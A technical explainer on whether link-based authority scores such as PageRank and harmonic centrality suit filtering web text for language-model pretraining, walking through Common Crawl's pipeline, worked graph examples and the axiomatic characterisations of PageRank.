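# Link-based authority scores for filtering pretraining data: what axioms can specify, and what machine-generated text changes

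## How link scores work and where they enter pretraining data

A large language model acquires most of its knowledge from a pretraining corpus, which can contain trillions of words and comes mostly from the public web. A crawler, a program that visits web pages and saves copies, collects the pages. Developers then discard most of them, and their choice of what to keep makes a large difference to the finished model. They can judge a page by its text or by its source, trusting a source more when other sources link to it. Google's first search engine used links in this way to rank pages, with a formula called PageRank.

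A link-based authority score is a number assigned to a page or site based only on its position in the network of links. A source-quality score is any number that a developer uses to decide how much of a source's text enters the corpus. Can a link-based authority score serve as a source-quality score? Was and Skibski (2020) proved in *Axiomatic Characterization of PageRank* that PageRank is the only scoring rule that satisfies a short list of axioms, which are properties a rule must have on every possible network. We can therefore ask whether a score for training data should satisfy each axiom too. Web pages now also include machine-generated text, meaning text that a language model wrote or substantially rewrote, and a link from such a page may be weaker evidence of quality than a link from a page that a person wrote. The evidence on these questions includes theorems, experiments that train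 models on differently chosen text, measurements of large crawls, surveys of where machine-generated text sits in the link network, and recorded cases of links that machines made.

### From crawl to corpus

Most openly documented corpora start from the free archive of web pages that Common Crawl, a US nonprofit, has been building since 2008. Common Crawl reports, citing a Mozilla Foundation count, that at least 64% of 47 language models from 2019 to 2023 were trained on some filtered version of its data.

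Selection starts before filtering, because a crawler has far more addresses than it can visit. Baack (2024), in *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data*, interviewed Common Crawl's staff and learned that its database held 25 billion addresses in August 2023. A monthly crawl at the time stopped at about three billion pages.

The next step is to extract the text from the saved HTML, leaving out menus and adverts. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) compared three extraction methods on a sample of about 900,000 pages. Common Crawl's plain-text files were, on average, about twice as long as the output of a dedicated extractor, and they contained many extra lines of navigation bars and copyright notices.

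After extraction come rules, the removal of duplicates, and a model that scores what remains. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CuraWeb*, published the count at each stage for an English corpus that they built from Common Crawl snapshots of 2013 to 2024:

| Stage | Documents left (billions) |
|---|---|
| English text after extraction | 184.9 |
| Exact copies removed | 41.4 |
| Spam and adult sites removed by a blocklist | 39.1 |
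| Rule-based cleaning | 34.2 |
| Scoring by a model | 23.2 |

Rule-based cleaning means simple tests such as a minimum word count or a ceiling on the share of symbols. With the thresholds that earlier pipelines used, the CuraWeb rules would have kept 12.7 billion documents instead of 34.2 billion. One of the old rules, meant to catch garbled pages, discarded any document with too small a share of alphabetic characters, so it also removed mathematics full of formulas. After the last stage in the table, the team removed near-copies, including pages built on one template with different numbers filled in, and sampled from the rest to reach two trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes much the same steps, in a slightly different order, for a model whose crawl data run to October 2025.

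The scoring model in such a pipeline is a quality classifier, which estimates a document's usefulness for pretraining from the text alone. The best one in the DataComp-LM experiments looks only at single words and pairs of neighbouring words. Its training set had about 400,000 documents, half of them examples of wanted text and half a random sample of web pages. The classifier gives every document in the pool a probability of belonging with the wanted examples, and the developer keeps the top 10%.

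To find out whether a filter works, one trains a model on what the filter keeps. Li, Fang and colleagues fixed the model size and the training recipe, varied only the data, and compared the resulting models on a CORE score, an average over 22 test tasks such as school science questions and sentence completion. They rescale the accuracy on each task so that guessing at random gives 0 and a perfect result gives 1:

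$$\text{centred accuracy} = \frac{\text{accuracy} - \text{chance}}{1 - \text{chance}}$$

On a test with four options per question, chance accuracy is 25%, so a model that answers 62.5% correctly scores 0.5. The published figures are the average multiplied by 100.

Ostendorff (2026), in *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data*, reviewed the filters in common use and found that they use only a page's text, not its links. The closest things to link information in production pipelines were domain blocklists and lists of pages that users had shared on social media.

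### The web graph

The web graph is a network whose arrows are hyperlinks and whose nodes can be pages, hosts or domains. A host is a single address name, such as en.wikipedia.org, and a domain is the registered name that covers all hosts under it, here wikipedia.org. A page graph can be turned into a host graph by drawing an arrow from one host to another if at least one page on the first links to a page on the second, as Network Repository describes for a 2012 crawl. A thousand links from one host to another then count the same as one.

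Common Crawl's *Host- and Domain-Level Web Graphs May, June, and July 2026* (2026) covers 240.4 million hosts with 3.7 billion links between them, and 118.0 million domains with 2.8 billion links. Common Crawl notes that the graphs contain every kind of link, including those through which a page loads an image, a font or a piece of code. A host that serves a popular font therefore collects many links that nobody meant as a sign of trust.

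The crawler has also never visited most of the nodes. *Common Crawl's First In-House Web Graph* (Nagel, 2017) counted 385 million hosts. The crawler had fetched pages from 65 million of them, and the other 320 million were in the graph only because some page linked to them. The gap persists in *February 2026 Crawl and Web Graphs* (Vaughan, 2026), which reports 288.6 million hosts in the graph and 45.5 million in that month's crawl. An unvisited host can receive links, but its own links are missing, so every score computed on the graph depends on links from a minority of hosts.

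Scores for single pages are rare at this scale, so a document usually gets the score of its host or domain. Li, Fang and colleagues tested PageRank as a filter by sorting documents into five bins, using the host scores that Common Crawl publishes. Inherited scores are coarse because many different sites can share one. Nagel (2023), in *Common Crawl*, counted 5.9 million subdomains under wordpress.com in a domain graph from 2021. At domain level, all those blogs share one score, which is among the highest on the web.

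### PageRank

In PageRank, each node passes a fixed fraction of its own score to the nodes it links to, in equal shares. In the form that Was and Skibski use, the score of node $v$ is

$$PR(v) = a \sum_{u \to v} \frac{PR(u)}{\text{out}(u)} + b(v)$$

where the sum runs over the links into $v$, and $\text{out}(u)$ is the number of links that leave $u$. The decay factor $a$ is the fraction that a node passes on, usually about 0.85. The baseline weight $b(v)$ is what a node has before any link counts. Often it is the same for all nodes, but it need not be. Someone who gives a positive baseline weight only to sources that they already trust gets a score that spreads outward from those sources along the links.

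The definition is circular, since each score depends on other scores, but it has exactly one solution. Take three nodes, with $a = 0.85$ and $b = 1$ for each. A links to B and C, B links to C, and C links to A. A has two outgoing links and so gives each target half of what it passes on:

$$PR(A) = 0.85\,PR(C) + 1$$

$$PR(B) = 0.425\,PR(A) + 1$$

$$PR(C) = 0.425\,PR(A) + 0.85\,PR(B) + 1$$

Substituting the second equation into the third gives $PR(C) = 0.78625\,PR(A) + 1.85$, and substituting that into the first leaves one unknown. The scores are about 7.76 for A, 4.30 for B and 7.95 for C. A and B have one incoming link each, but A scores far higher because its link comes from C, which has a high score and links only to A, while B gets half of what A passes on.

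PageRank's inventors explained it with an imaginary surfer who starts on a random page. At every step, she clicks a random link on the page with probability $a$ or jumps to a random page with probability $1 - a$. In the long run, the share of her time that she spends on a page is proportional to its PageRank. In the example, she spends about 39% of her time on A, 21% on B and 40% on C. Was and Skibski also describe a surfer who stops instead of jumping. For her, PageRank is proportional to the expected number of visits. The scores in the example add up to 20 because a surfer who stops with probability 0.15 after each visit makes $1/0.15 \approx 6.67$ visits on average, and one surfer starts from each of the three nodes.

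### Harmonic centrality

Common Crawl relies mainly on a different measure. The harmonic centrality of a node is the sum, over all other nodes, of one divided by their link distance to it:

$$H(v) = \sum_{u \neq v} \frac{1}{d(u,v)}$$

Here $d(u,v)$ is the fewest clicks needed to get from $u$ to $v$, and a node with no path to $v$ adds nothing. In the example, C is one click from both A and B, so it scores 2. A is one click from C and two from B, so it scores 1.5. B is one click from A and two from C, so it also scores 1.5. Harmonic centrality therefore scores A and B equally, while PageRank scores A well above B.

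One more node turns the tie into a reversal. Let D link to B and receive no links itself.

| Node | PageRank | Harmonic centrality | PageRank with D | Harmonic centrality with D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7.76 | 1.5 | 9.61 | 1.83 |
| B | 4.30 | 1.5 | 5.93 | 2.5 |
| C | 7.95 | 2 | 10.13 | 2.5 |
| D | – | – | 1 | 0 |

PageRank still ranks A above B, but harmonic centrality now ranks B above A and level with C. Harmonic centrality ignores the source of a link and how many other links that source makes, so a direct link from the obscure D adds as much to B as the direct link from C adds to A. Common Crawl says it prefers harmonic centrality because artificial links inflate it less easily than PageRank.

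### How link scores steer the crawl

Common Crawl has always used some outside judgement of importance to decide what to fetch. Nagel, an engineer there, describes the history. From 2008 to 2012, its own crawler computed PageRank. From 2013, it crawled lists of addresses from the search engine blekko, which donated its rankings of 140 million websites. When the donations stopped, Common Crawl built its own link graph, and since 2017 it has used harmonic centrality to set crawl priorities.

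A domain's score limits how many addresses Common Crawl allows it. In 2022, Common Crawl allowed a top-ranked domain up to 35 million addresses, and allowed 1,000 for a domain that ranked below 64 million or was new to the crawler. Limits for the domains in between fell along a logarithmic scale. The crawler uses a domain's score and link counts to rank the individual pages within it. Baack reports that the cut-off score varies with the monthly quota, and that the system raises the priority of addresses that are new or that it has not visited for a while. Each link graph is built from three monthly crawls and guides the next three, so earlier crawls influence later ones.

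So link authority shapes a corpus even when no later filter uses links. Common Crawl's blog describes reasoning that search marketers have noticed, in which sites with higher harmonic centrality are crawled more often, appear in more of the monthly archives, and so have a larger presence in training data. Deduplication undoes part of this by collapsing repeated copies of an unchanged page into one, but it cannot add a page that the crawler never fetched. The score therefore still affects which hosts are included and how much of each, although Ostendorff found almost no correlation between how fully Common Crawl had fetched a host and how highly quality filters rate its pages.

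Developers have also used links as votes by people. For GPT-2, in 2019, OpenAI built a corpus called WebText from pages linked in Reddit posts with a score of at least three. An open successor, OpenWebText2, took every URL that Reddit users had shared and upvoted at least three times up to April 2020. EleutherAI then used OpenWebText2 as the example of good text for a classifier, which it ran over Common Crawl. Baack objects that upvotes are a poor measure of quality because Reddit's users are a fairly uniform group and include toxic communities. These votes do have an advantage over link scores, because somebody had to approve of the particular page and not just its site.

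### Three meanings of "quality"

Common Crawl's director told Baack that a crawl ten times larger would be of lower quality because it would reach lower-ranked pages and bring in more junk. Quality here means authority among sources, in the sense that other sites link to the site that hosts the page. A link score measures this fairly directly.

A reader who calls a page good usually means that it has merit, which includes being accurate, clear and worth knowing. Merit has several parts. Li, Zhou and colleagues score writing (coherence, logic) separately from content (expertise, density of information), because fluent pages can be empty, and knowledge that is hard to find elsewhere may be written up clumsily.

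A model's developer, by contrast, wants text that makes the model better. Ostendorff uses "quality" to mean a classifier's prediction of how useful a text will be in pretraining. He warns that this prediction is only a proxy for test results, which are themselves an imperfect measure of how good a model is.

There is some reason to doubt that authority, merit and training value go together. Li, Fang and colleagues trained several versions of their classifier that differed only in the examples of wanted text, kept the top 10% of documents under each, and trained a seven-billion-parameter model on each selection. The CORE score was 35.7 with Wikipedia, one of the most linked-to sites, as the example, and 34.7 with OpenWebText2, which contains pages that Reddit users had voted for. The best result, 41.0, came from a mixture of instructions with answers and highly rated replies from a Reddit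 forum where people explain things in simple terms. The same team found human judgements of a document's quality to be of limited use for picking training data. None of these experiments tested a link score, and a classifier that selects text resembling Wikipedia is different from a filter that favours pages Wikipedia links to. But the results do mean that justifying PageRank as a measure of authority is not enough to justify using it to choose training data. That also requires showing, for each axiom, that the property still makes sense when the aim is a better model.

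## The theorems that characterise PageRank

The axioms for PageRank come from social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine individual preferences into one ranking. Altman and Tennenholtz (2005), in *Ranking Systems*, applied the theory to the web by treating each page as a voter that prefers the pages it links to over the rest. Unlike in an ordinary election, the voters are also the candidates, so a vote for a page also affects how much that page's own votes should count. This changes which requirements are reasonable. In the classical theory, a new candidate should not alter the order of the existing ones. *Reputation Systems* (2012) rejects that requirement for this setting because a new page brings new votes about the existing pages.

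### Descriptive and normative uses of axioms

Altman and Tennenholtz distinguish two uses of axioms. In the descriptive use, one starts from a rule and looks for a short list of properties that only that rule satisfies in full. In the normative use, one starts from the properties one wants and asks whether any rule has them all. There may be no such rule. The economist Kenneth Arrow, for example, proved that no voting rule satisfies a certain short list of minimal requirements.

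The same thing can happen with web pages. Altman (2007), in *The Axiomatic Approach to Ranking Systems*, considered two requirements:

- A page outranks another if its links come from higher-ranked pages, as long as the linking pages have equally many links themselves.
- The order of two pages depends only on how the pages that link to them rank against one another.

No rule that works on every graph meets both requirements. Altman's proof uses two small graphs. In each, one page has links from a low-ranked page and a high-ranked page, and another has links from two pages tied in the middle. The first requirement means that the page with links from the tied pages must rank higher in one graph and lower in the other, but the second requires the same order in both graphs.

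Was and Skibski report that Boldi and Vigna tested popular measures against three axioms in 2014, and that only harmonic centrality, the measure Common Crawl uses, satisfied all three. One of them, the size axiom, compares a group of pages that all link to each other with a separate ring in which each page links only to the next. If one group grows while the other stays fixed, the pages in the growing group should eventually score higher. A page in a ring of $p$ pages has harmonic centrality $1 + \frac{1}{2} + \dots + \frac{1}{p-1}$. This sum has no upper limit, so a big enough ring overtakes any fixed group. *Properties and Expressivity of Linear Geometric Centralities* (2025) covers scores in which a page at distance $d$ contributes $1/d^{\gamma}$, and proves that they satisfy the size axiom only if $\gamma \le 1$. Harmonic centrality is the case $\gamma = 1$, the largest value allowed.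 PageRank fails the size axiom because, with a decay factor of 0.85 and baseline weights of 1, every page in either group scores $1/0.15 \approx 6.67$, however large the group is.

A developer who needs a source-quality score has to decide which properties it should have. The theorems about PageRank describe the properties PageRank has, which gives the developer a list to examine, but they don't establish whether those properties are desirable.

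### Altman and Tennenholtz's five axioms

Altman and Tennenholtz work with a simplified PageRank, in which each node passes on its whole score and has no baseline weight:

$$r(v) = \sum_{u \to v} \frac{r(u)}{\text{out}(u)}$$

They apply it only to strongly connected graphs, where every node can be reached from every other by following links. On these graphs, the equation determines the scores up to a common multiple, which is enough for a ranking. In the earlier example, A links to B and C, B links to C, and C links to A. If A's score is 1, B gets 1/2 from A, and C gets 1/2 from A and 1/2 from B. A and C therefore tie at 1, and B ranks last.

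Under the isomorphism axiom, the names of the nodes make no difference to the ranking. If two pages link only to each other, swapping their names gives the same graph, so they must tie.

Under the self edge axiom, adding a link from a page to itself moves the page ahead of any page it previously tied with, never moves it down, and leaves the order of the other pages unchanged. If A in the example also links to itself, it passes only two thirds of its score to other pages. The scores become 1 for A, 1/3 for B and 2/3 for C. A now ranks above C, and C still ranks above B.

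Under the vote by committee axiom, a page can vote through intermediate pages without changing the order of the original pages. Suppose A links to B and C. Replace those links with links to two new pages, X and Y, that each link to both B and C. X and Y each receive 1/2 of A's vote, and each passes 1/4 to B and 1/4 to C. B and C still receive 1/2 each, so the order of A, B and C stays the same.

Collapsing concerns merging two pages that have the same outgoing links. No page may link to both of them, and neither may link to itself or the other. Suppose C is really two pages, one linked from A and the other from B, and both link only to A. Each of these two pages scores 1/2. Merging them gives a single C with a score of 1, and A remains ahead of B.

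The proxy axiom lets us remove an intermediate page. Suppose that pages P and Q rank equally and link only to page M, which links to R and S. We can then delete M and link P to R and Q to S without changing the order of the remaining pages. For example, if R links to Q and S links to P, the graph is strongly connected, M scores 2, and the other four pages score 1 each. Without M, those four pages form a ring and still tie.

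Altman and Tennenholtz prove that a ranking rule on strongly connected graphs satisfies all five axioms if and only if it gives the same ranking as simplified PageRank.

### How the proof shrinks a graph

To show that PageRank satisfies each axiom, we write down the scores after the change the axiom describes and check that they solve the PageRank equation. Conversely, Altman and Tennenholtz show that the axioms determine the order of any two nodes, $a$ and $b$. They change the graph in steps that preserve this order until no other original nodes are left.

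1. Put a new node in the middle of every link. The axioms imply that adding or removing a node with one incoming and one outgoing link does not affect the order of the others. The graphs allow at most one direct link from one node to another, but with midpoints two nodes can have several connections.
2. Choose another original node, $x$, and remove its connections to itself. If $x$ has $k$ outgoing connections, make $k$ copies of every outgoing connection of each node that leads to $x$. The axioms imply that such copying does not matter either.
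3. Delete $x$ and join its incoming connections to its outgoing ones, so that each node that led to $x$ now leads directly to each of $x$'s targets. Tidy up the midpoints, and repeat from step 2 until only $a$ and $b$ remain.
4. Multiply $a$'s outgoing connections by the number that run from $b$ to $a$, and $b$'s by the number that run from $a$ to $b$. There are now equally many in each direction.
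5. Count the connections that $a$ and $b$ have to themselves. If the counts are equal, the graph looks the same with $a$ and $b$ swapped, so the two tie by isomorphism. If not, add self links to the node with fewer until the counts match. The two now tie, and since self links only help, the node with fewer must have been behind.

In the three-page example, we can compare A and C by removing B. A then has two connections to C, one of which is the old route through B, and C has one connection to A. Step 4 doubles C's connection, so each page has two connections to the other. Neither page has a connection to itself, so they tie.

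To compare B with C, the procedure removes A. Because A has two outgoing links, step 2 doubles C's connection to A. Once A is removed, C leads once to B and once to itself, and B leads once to C. C ranks higher because it has one self connection and B has none. Both results agree with the scores of 1, 1/2 and 1, although the procedure never calculated a score.

### What the simplified version leaves out

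The theorem covers the order of pages but not their scores. The order would be enough for a filter that keeps the top tenth of sources, but a developer who wants to take twice as much text from one source as from another needs the scores.

It also does not apply to the web as it is. Was and Skibski note that pairs of pages with no path from one to the other are very common. The problem is severe in Common Crawl's host graph, where most hosts are unvisited and no path leads out of them. The simplified PageRank breaks down on such graphs because a surfer who never jumps gets stuck, and a page with no incoming links scores zero and adds nothing to the scores of the pages it links to.

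PageRank in its usual form avoids this with its decay factor and baseline weights, but Was and Skibski show that it then satisfies only two of the five axioms, isomorphism and collapsing. It violates self edge, vote by committee and proxy. The last two fail because the decay factor reduces the score passed on at every additional page on a route. In the example with a decay factor of 0.85, C scores 7.95 and A scores 7.76. Suppose A's two links are replaced by a single link to a new page that links to B and C, and the new page has a baseline weight of zero so that it contributes nothing of its own. A then scores 5.96 and C scores 5.83, which reverses their order. Altman himself describes the 2005 result as one about an "idealized version" of PageRank.

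### Was and Skibski's six axioms

Was and Skibski characterise PageRank with the decay factor, on every graph, and they characterise the scores and not just the order. A page in their graphs may have several links to the same target. Each node also comes with a baseline weight, which the axioms take as given. The six axioms are:

- *Node Deletion.* Removing a node that has no links in or out does not change any other node's score.
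- *Edge Deletion.* Removing a link does not change the score of any node that cannot be reached from the page the link was on.
- *Edge Multiplication.* Making the same number of copies of every outgoing link of a node does not change any score.
- *Edge Swap.* If two nodes have equal scores and equally many outgoing links, exchanging the target of one link with the target of a link from the other does not change any score.
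- *Node Redirect.* If two nodes have the same outgoing links, merging them adds up their scores and does not change any other score. The merged node takes over the incoming links of both and the sum of their baseline weights.
- *Baseline.* A node with no links in or out has a score equal to its baseline weight.

Together, Node Deletion and Edge Deletion mean that a node's score depends only on the part of the graph that can reach it. Edge Swap means that if two pages each have a score of 1 and one outgoing link, one to a news site and the other to a shop, swapping the links' targets doesn't change any scores.

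To check Edge Multiplication, let A link three times to B and three times to C. Each of its six links now carries a sixth of what A passes on, so B gets

$$3 \times \frac{0.85}{6}\,PR(A) = 0.425\,PR(A)$$

as before, and so does C. The equations have not changed, and neither have the scores of 7.76, 4.30 and 7.95. The copying has to be even, however. If A adds a second link to B but not to C, B receives two thirds of what A passes on instead of half, and its score rises from 4.30 to 5.17.

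For Node Redirect, split C into two pages again, C₁ with the link from A and C₂ with the link from B, both linking only to A. Give each a baseline weight of 0.5:

$$PR(C_1) = 0.425 \times 7.76 + 0.5 \approx 3.80$$

$$PR(C_2) = 0.85 \times 4.30 + 0.5 \approx 4.15$$

The two copies' scores sum to 7.95, the score of the single C, and A and B keep their scores. The scores are preserved because the weights of the two copies add up to the weight of the original. If each new copy had a full baseline weight, as in the common version where all pages have equal weight, splitting a page would increase the total.

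Harmonic centrality fails this test. A's score is 1.5 when C is one page and 2.5 when C is two pages, because both pages are one click from A. Decay centrality is a similar measure in which a page at distance $d$ contributes $a^d$. Was and Skibski find that it violates Edge Swap, Node Redirect and Baseline.

### How the axioms produce the formula

The theorem is that a scoring rule satisfies the six axioms if and only if it is PageRank for some decay factor of at least 0 and less than 1. The axioms determine how a page's influence is divided among its links, but not how much influence links have, so they do not select 0.85 or any other decay factor. With a decay factor of 0, every page's score is its baseline weight, so even a rule that ignores links satisfies all six axioms.

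The proof builds up the formula from simple graphs. Suppose some rule satisfies the axioms, and take a node with no incoming links. Edge Deletion implies that removing the node's outgoing links does not affect its score. The node is then isolated, and Baseline implies that its score equals its baseline weight.

Now suppose a node with weight $x$ links to one node with weight zero. If two such pairs have source weights $x$ and $y$, Node Redirect lets us merge the two targets and then the two sources. This gives a single pair with source weight $x + y$, and its target's score is the sum of the original targets' scores. Since scores add in this way and are never negative, the target's score must be a fixed multiple of the source's weight, $a \cdot x$, where $a$ is the decay factor.

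To see why $a$ is below 1, let $y$ be the score of a page that has weight 1 and links only to itself. Add a second page with weight $y$, no incoming links and one link to a dead end. Both pages score $y$ and have one outgoing link, so by Edge Swap they can exchange link targets without changing their scores. The first page's only incoming link now comes from the second page, so $y = 1 + a y$. This equation has a finite, non-negative solution only if $a < 1$.

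The division by the number of links takes three axioms. Let a node with weight $x$ link once to each of $k$ targets.

1. By Node Redirect, we can split it into $k$ copies, each with weight $x/k$ and a link to every target.
2. By Edge Swap, the copies can trade links until the first copy has all $k$ of its links to the first target, the second copy all of its links to the second target, and so on.
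3. By Edge Multiplication, $k$ links to one target are equivalent to one link.

The result is $k$ separate pairs, and each target scores $a \cdot x/k$.

For larger graphs without cycles, Was and Skibski split a page that has several incoming links into pages with one incoming link each, and add up the scores. They then use Edge Swap to exchange each linking page for a new page with the same score and number of links, which reduces the problem to the case just solved. If the graph has cycles, they choose a page on one of them, move all its outgoing links to a new page whose weight equals the chosen page's PageRank, and link the chosen page to a dead end instead. The resulting graph has fewer cycles, and once they have proved the result for it, they use Edge Swap to put the links back.

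Conversely, PageRank satisfies the axioms. Most of them follow from reading a page's score as the expected number of visits by a random surfer who stops with a fixed probability at each step. For example, copying all of a page's links does not change the surfer's chance of going to any particular target, so it does not change the expected number of visits.

None of the six is redundant. For each one, Was and Skibski give a different rule that satisfies the other five:

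| Axiom given up | A rule that satisfies the other five |
|---|---|
| Node Deletion | PageRank with a decay factor that shrinks as the graph's total baseline weight grows |
| Edge Deletion | PageRank, but pages without outgoing links get double credit for incoming links |
| Edge Multiplication | PageRank with each vote divided by the number of links plus one |
| Edge Swap | Each page passes on its baseline weight, in equal shares, and nothing that it received |
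| Node Redirect | Each page passes on one unit, in equal shares, whatever its score |
| Baseline | PageRank multiplied by two |

### What separates PageRank from its relatives

PageRank belongs to a family of measures, the feedback centralities, in which a node's score depends on the scores of the nodes that link to it. *A Unified Framework for Extending Centrality Measures to Groups* (2026) writes its main members as settings of one formula. For graphs whose links have a direction, the formula for the four classic ones is

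$$F(v) = a \sum_{u \to v} \frac{F(u)}{\text{out}(u)^d} + b(v)$$

where $d$ is 0 or 1. If $d = 1$, a node divides its vote among its links, as in PageRank. If $d = 0$, every link carries the node's full score, however many links there are. Eigenvector centrality and Katz centrality work in this way. Katz prestige is another name for the simplified PageRank of the 2005 theorem.

Was and Skibski describe the difference in terms of what moves through the network. A surfer or a sum of money can follow only one link at a time, while a virus or a rumour can spread along all the links at once.

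Was and Skibski (2021), in *An Axiom System for Feedback Centralities*, characterise all four measures with seven axioms, five for each measure. Three hold for the whole family. Edge Deletion is one, and another is Locality, under which parts of the graph that are not connected to a node have no effect on it. The third, Node Combination, resembles Node Redirect but also covers nodes with different outgoing links, provided that the links are first rescaled in proportion to the nodes' scores. The remaining four axioms form two pairs, and each measure satisfies one axiom from each pair:

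| Measure | Divides its vote? | Baseline weight in the formula? | Axiom about a node's links | Axiom about a simple graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eigenvector centrality | No | No | Edge Compensation | Cycle |
| Katz centrality | No | Yes | Edge Compensation | Baseline |
| Katz prestige | Yes | No | Edge Multiplication | Cycle |
| PageRank | Yes | Yes | Edge Multiplication | Baseline |

PageRank and Katz centrality differ in a single axiom. Katz centrality satisfies Edge Compensation instead of Edge Multiplication. Under Edge Compensation, multiplying the strength of a node's outgoing links by ten leaves the other nodes' scores unchanged only if the strength of its incoming links and its baseline weight are also divided by ten. The node's own score then falls to a tenth of its previous value.

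The three-page example shows the effect when A makes ten copies of each of its links. The table gives each page's share of the total score, with a decay factor of 0.85 for PageRank and 0.2 for Katz centrality. Katz centrality has no valid solution here at higher values such as 0.85.

| Measure | A, B, C before (%) | A, B, C after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Eigenvector centrality | 32.5, 24.5, 43.0 | 13.6, 37.9, 48.5 |
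| Katz centrality | 32.0, 30.9, 37.1 | 15.8, 38.3, 45.9 |
| Katz prestige | 40, 20, 40 | 40, 20, 40 |
| PageRank | 38.8, 21.5, 39.7 | 38.8, 21.5, 39.7 |

Under the two measures that do not divide the vote, B overtakes A only because A repeated its links. Links take no effort to make, so Was and Skibski regard protection against such repetition as fundamental to PageRank's design.

Katz prestige and PageRank differ on two axioms, Baseline and Cycle. Cycle requires that in a ring of equally strong links, every node's score is the average of the baseline weights. If one page in a ring of three has a weight of 3 and the others have zero, each page scores 1 under Katz prestige, whichever page has the weight. Under PageRank, the page with the weight scores 7.77, the next 6.61 and the last 5.62, so the scores depend on where the weight is placed. Spreading trust outward from chosen sources requires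 this dependence, because on a strongly connected graph Katz prestige scores are the same however the weight is distributed.

Eigenvector centrality differs from PageRank in both pairs. However, eigenvector centrality and Katz centrality each fail only one of the 2020 paper's six axioms, Edge Multiplication, when the axioms are restricted to graphs on which each measure exists. In that paper, eigenvector centrality exists only for strongly connected graphs, which have no isolated pages, so it satisfies Baseline trivially.

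Economists characterised a member of this family before computer scientists did. *The measurement of intellectual influence* (Palacios-Huerta and Volij, 2004) proved that exactly one method for ranking journals satisfies four axioms about citations. The method amounts to dividing a journal's Katz prestige by the number of articles it published. One of the axioms is essentially Edge Multiplication, which here means that a journal does not gain influence over the ranking by printing longer reference lists.

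### What one accepts by using PageRank

A characterisation theorem lets us judge PageRank by its properties instead of its formula. PageRank is the only measure that satisfies all six properties on every graph, so anyone who uses it must accept all six. Was and Skibski give an example where one of them is a drawback. Researchers have used PageRank to find the best tennis player in history, with a link from the loser to the winner for each match. Edge Multiplication implies that the top player would still rank first if each of their defeats were copied a thousand times. This property protects a web ranking from repeated links, but it makes no sense for lost matches.

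In *Power in Liquid Democracy*, Grossi, Nitsche and colleagues (2026) reject PageRank for a different purpose, measuring power in liquid democracy, where people can delegate their vote to someone who may delegate it further. If two people delegate to each other and each delegation takes effect with probability 0.85, PageRank gives each of them a score of 6.67, although there are only two votes, because it counts a vote again every time it returns to someone it has already reached. They prefer a measure that counts only the first arrival, which gives each person 1.85, and they prove that it is the only one that satisfies a list of axioms written for delegation.

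A list of attractive axioms can also conflict with other attractive axioms. In *The Measurement of Intellectual Influence*, Serrano (2004) responded to Palacios-Huerta and Volij by identifying a further property that their journal ranking violates. He also doubted that the original axioms remain appealing once different types of citation are distinguished. The disagreement was about which properties a measure of influence ought to have, which a uniqueness proof cannot settle, and not about whether the proof was correct.

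Objections to an axiom also have limits, because the axioms cover every possible graph, including graphs that look nothing like the web. A counterexample shows that PageRank is not the right rule for every graph, but it might still work well on the graph a developer has.

Neither list of axioms refers to page content. If the text of every page were replaced with nonsense and the links left alone, all the axioms would still hold and every PageRank score would be the same, unless the baseline weights took the text into account. The theorems therefore show which properties a developer accepts by using PageRank, but they give no reason to believe that a page with a high score is accurate, well written or useful for training.

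## Which axioms a source-quality score should satisfy

An axiom can rule a measure out for a particular use, as Was and Skibski's tennis example shows. If the three-page graph records matches, with each link running from loser to winner, then A has lost to B and C, B has lost to C, and C has lost to A. C ranks first with a score of 7.95. If C then loses to A another 999 times, all of C's links still lead to A, so by Edge Multiplication no score changes, and C still ranks first with two wins and 1,000 losses.

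We can test the axioms for training data in the same way. Each axiom specifies a change to the graph and limits how that change may affect the scores. If the change happens on the real web and ought to affect how much text a developer takes from a source, the axiom is wrong for this purpose. Was and Skibski wrote their axioms for ranking pages, so the conclusions here are our arguments from the definitions, not their findings.

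A source-quality score can determine how much a source's links count towards other sources' scores, and how much of the source's own text goes into the corpus. PageRank provides one number for both uses, but it helps to separate them because several axioms suit only the first.

### Who the source is

The isomorphism axiom requires that a site's score not depend on its name. This is attractive because no site can gain from being famous or from being the developer's business partner. Was and Skibski remark that all reasonable centrality measures satisfy this axiom.

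The drawback is that sources in matching positions must tie. *Properties and Expressivity of Linear Geometric Centralities* proves that every such measure produces ties on any graph whose nodes can trade places without changing the pattern of links. Suppose a directory links to two hosts that have no other links in or out. One holds a chemistry textbook and the other holds fake product reviews. Swapping them leaves the graph unchanged, so they get the same score. Most hosts in Common Crawl's graph are unvisited and have no known outgoing links, and any two of these with links from the same hosts must tie, so such ties are probably common.

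The isomorphism axiom should therefore be changed to require equal scores only for sources with the same position in the link graph and the same outside assessment. Was and Skibski's graphs already allow this, because each node has a baseline weight, and nodes with different weights can have different scores.

The Baseline axiom sets an isolated page's score equal to its baseline weight, so the weight is where outside knowledge can enter. Was and Skibski list earlier uses of the weight: a person's own bookmarks, how well a page fits a topic, and whether somebody trusts the page. For training data, the weight could be a quality classifier's average rating of a host's text. The axiom is worth keeping because a good host that nobody links to would then keep a decent score, which is impossible without baseline weights.

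However, the weight only adds to a score, so a low weight cannot cancel what a host gains from links. Suppose a reviewer finds C's text worthless and sets its weight to zero, while A and B keep a weight of 1. The scores become 5.19 for A, 3.21 for B and 4.93 for C. C still ranks well above B because of the links it receives. A developer who wants to exclude bad text from well-linked hosts needs to apply a separate filter after the link score.

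### Links that cost nothing

Self edge, one of the five axioms in Altman and Tennenholtz's 2005 theorem, requires that a page gain by linking to itself. They call it quite intuitive, and it does fit the random surfer model, since a surfer who can click a link back to the same page will spend more time there. But it makes no sense as a requirement on evidence, because we learn nothing about a source from its recommendation of itself.

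PageRank with a decay factor formally violates self edge, since a self link can reorder the other pages, but the page with the self link still gains. In the three-page example, A starts in second place:

| A's links | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| One each to B and C | 7.76 | 4.30 | 7.95 |
| One each to A, B and C | 9.49 | 3.69 | 6.82 |
| 98 to A, one each to B and C | 16.74 | 1.14 | 2.11 |

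With 98 self links, A holds 84% of the total score. A host graph that kept links between pages of the same host would count their menu and footer links as self links. The axiom should be rejected and replaced with an easy rule, which is to delete a source's links to itself before computing any scores.

Edge Multiplication deals with another kind of link that site owners can add without effort. Site templates repeat the same links on thousands of pages. If a site copies all its links equally often, the copies add no information about the targets, so the scores should not change.

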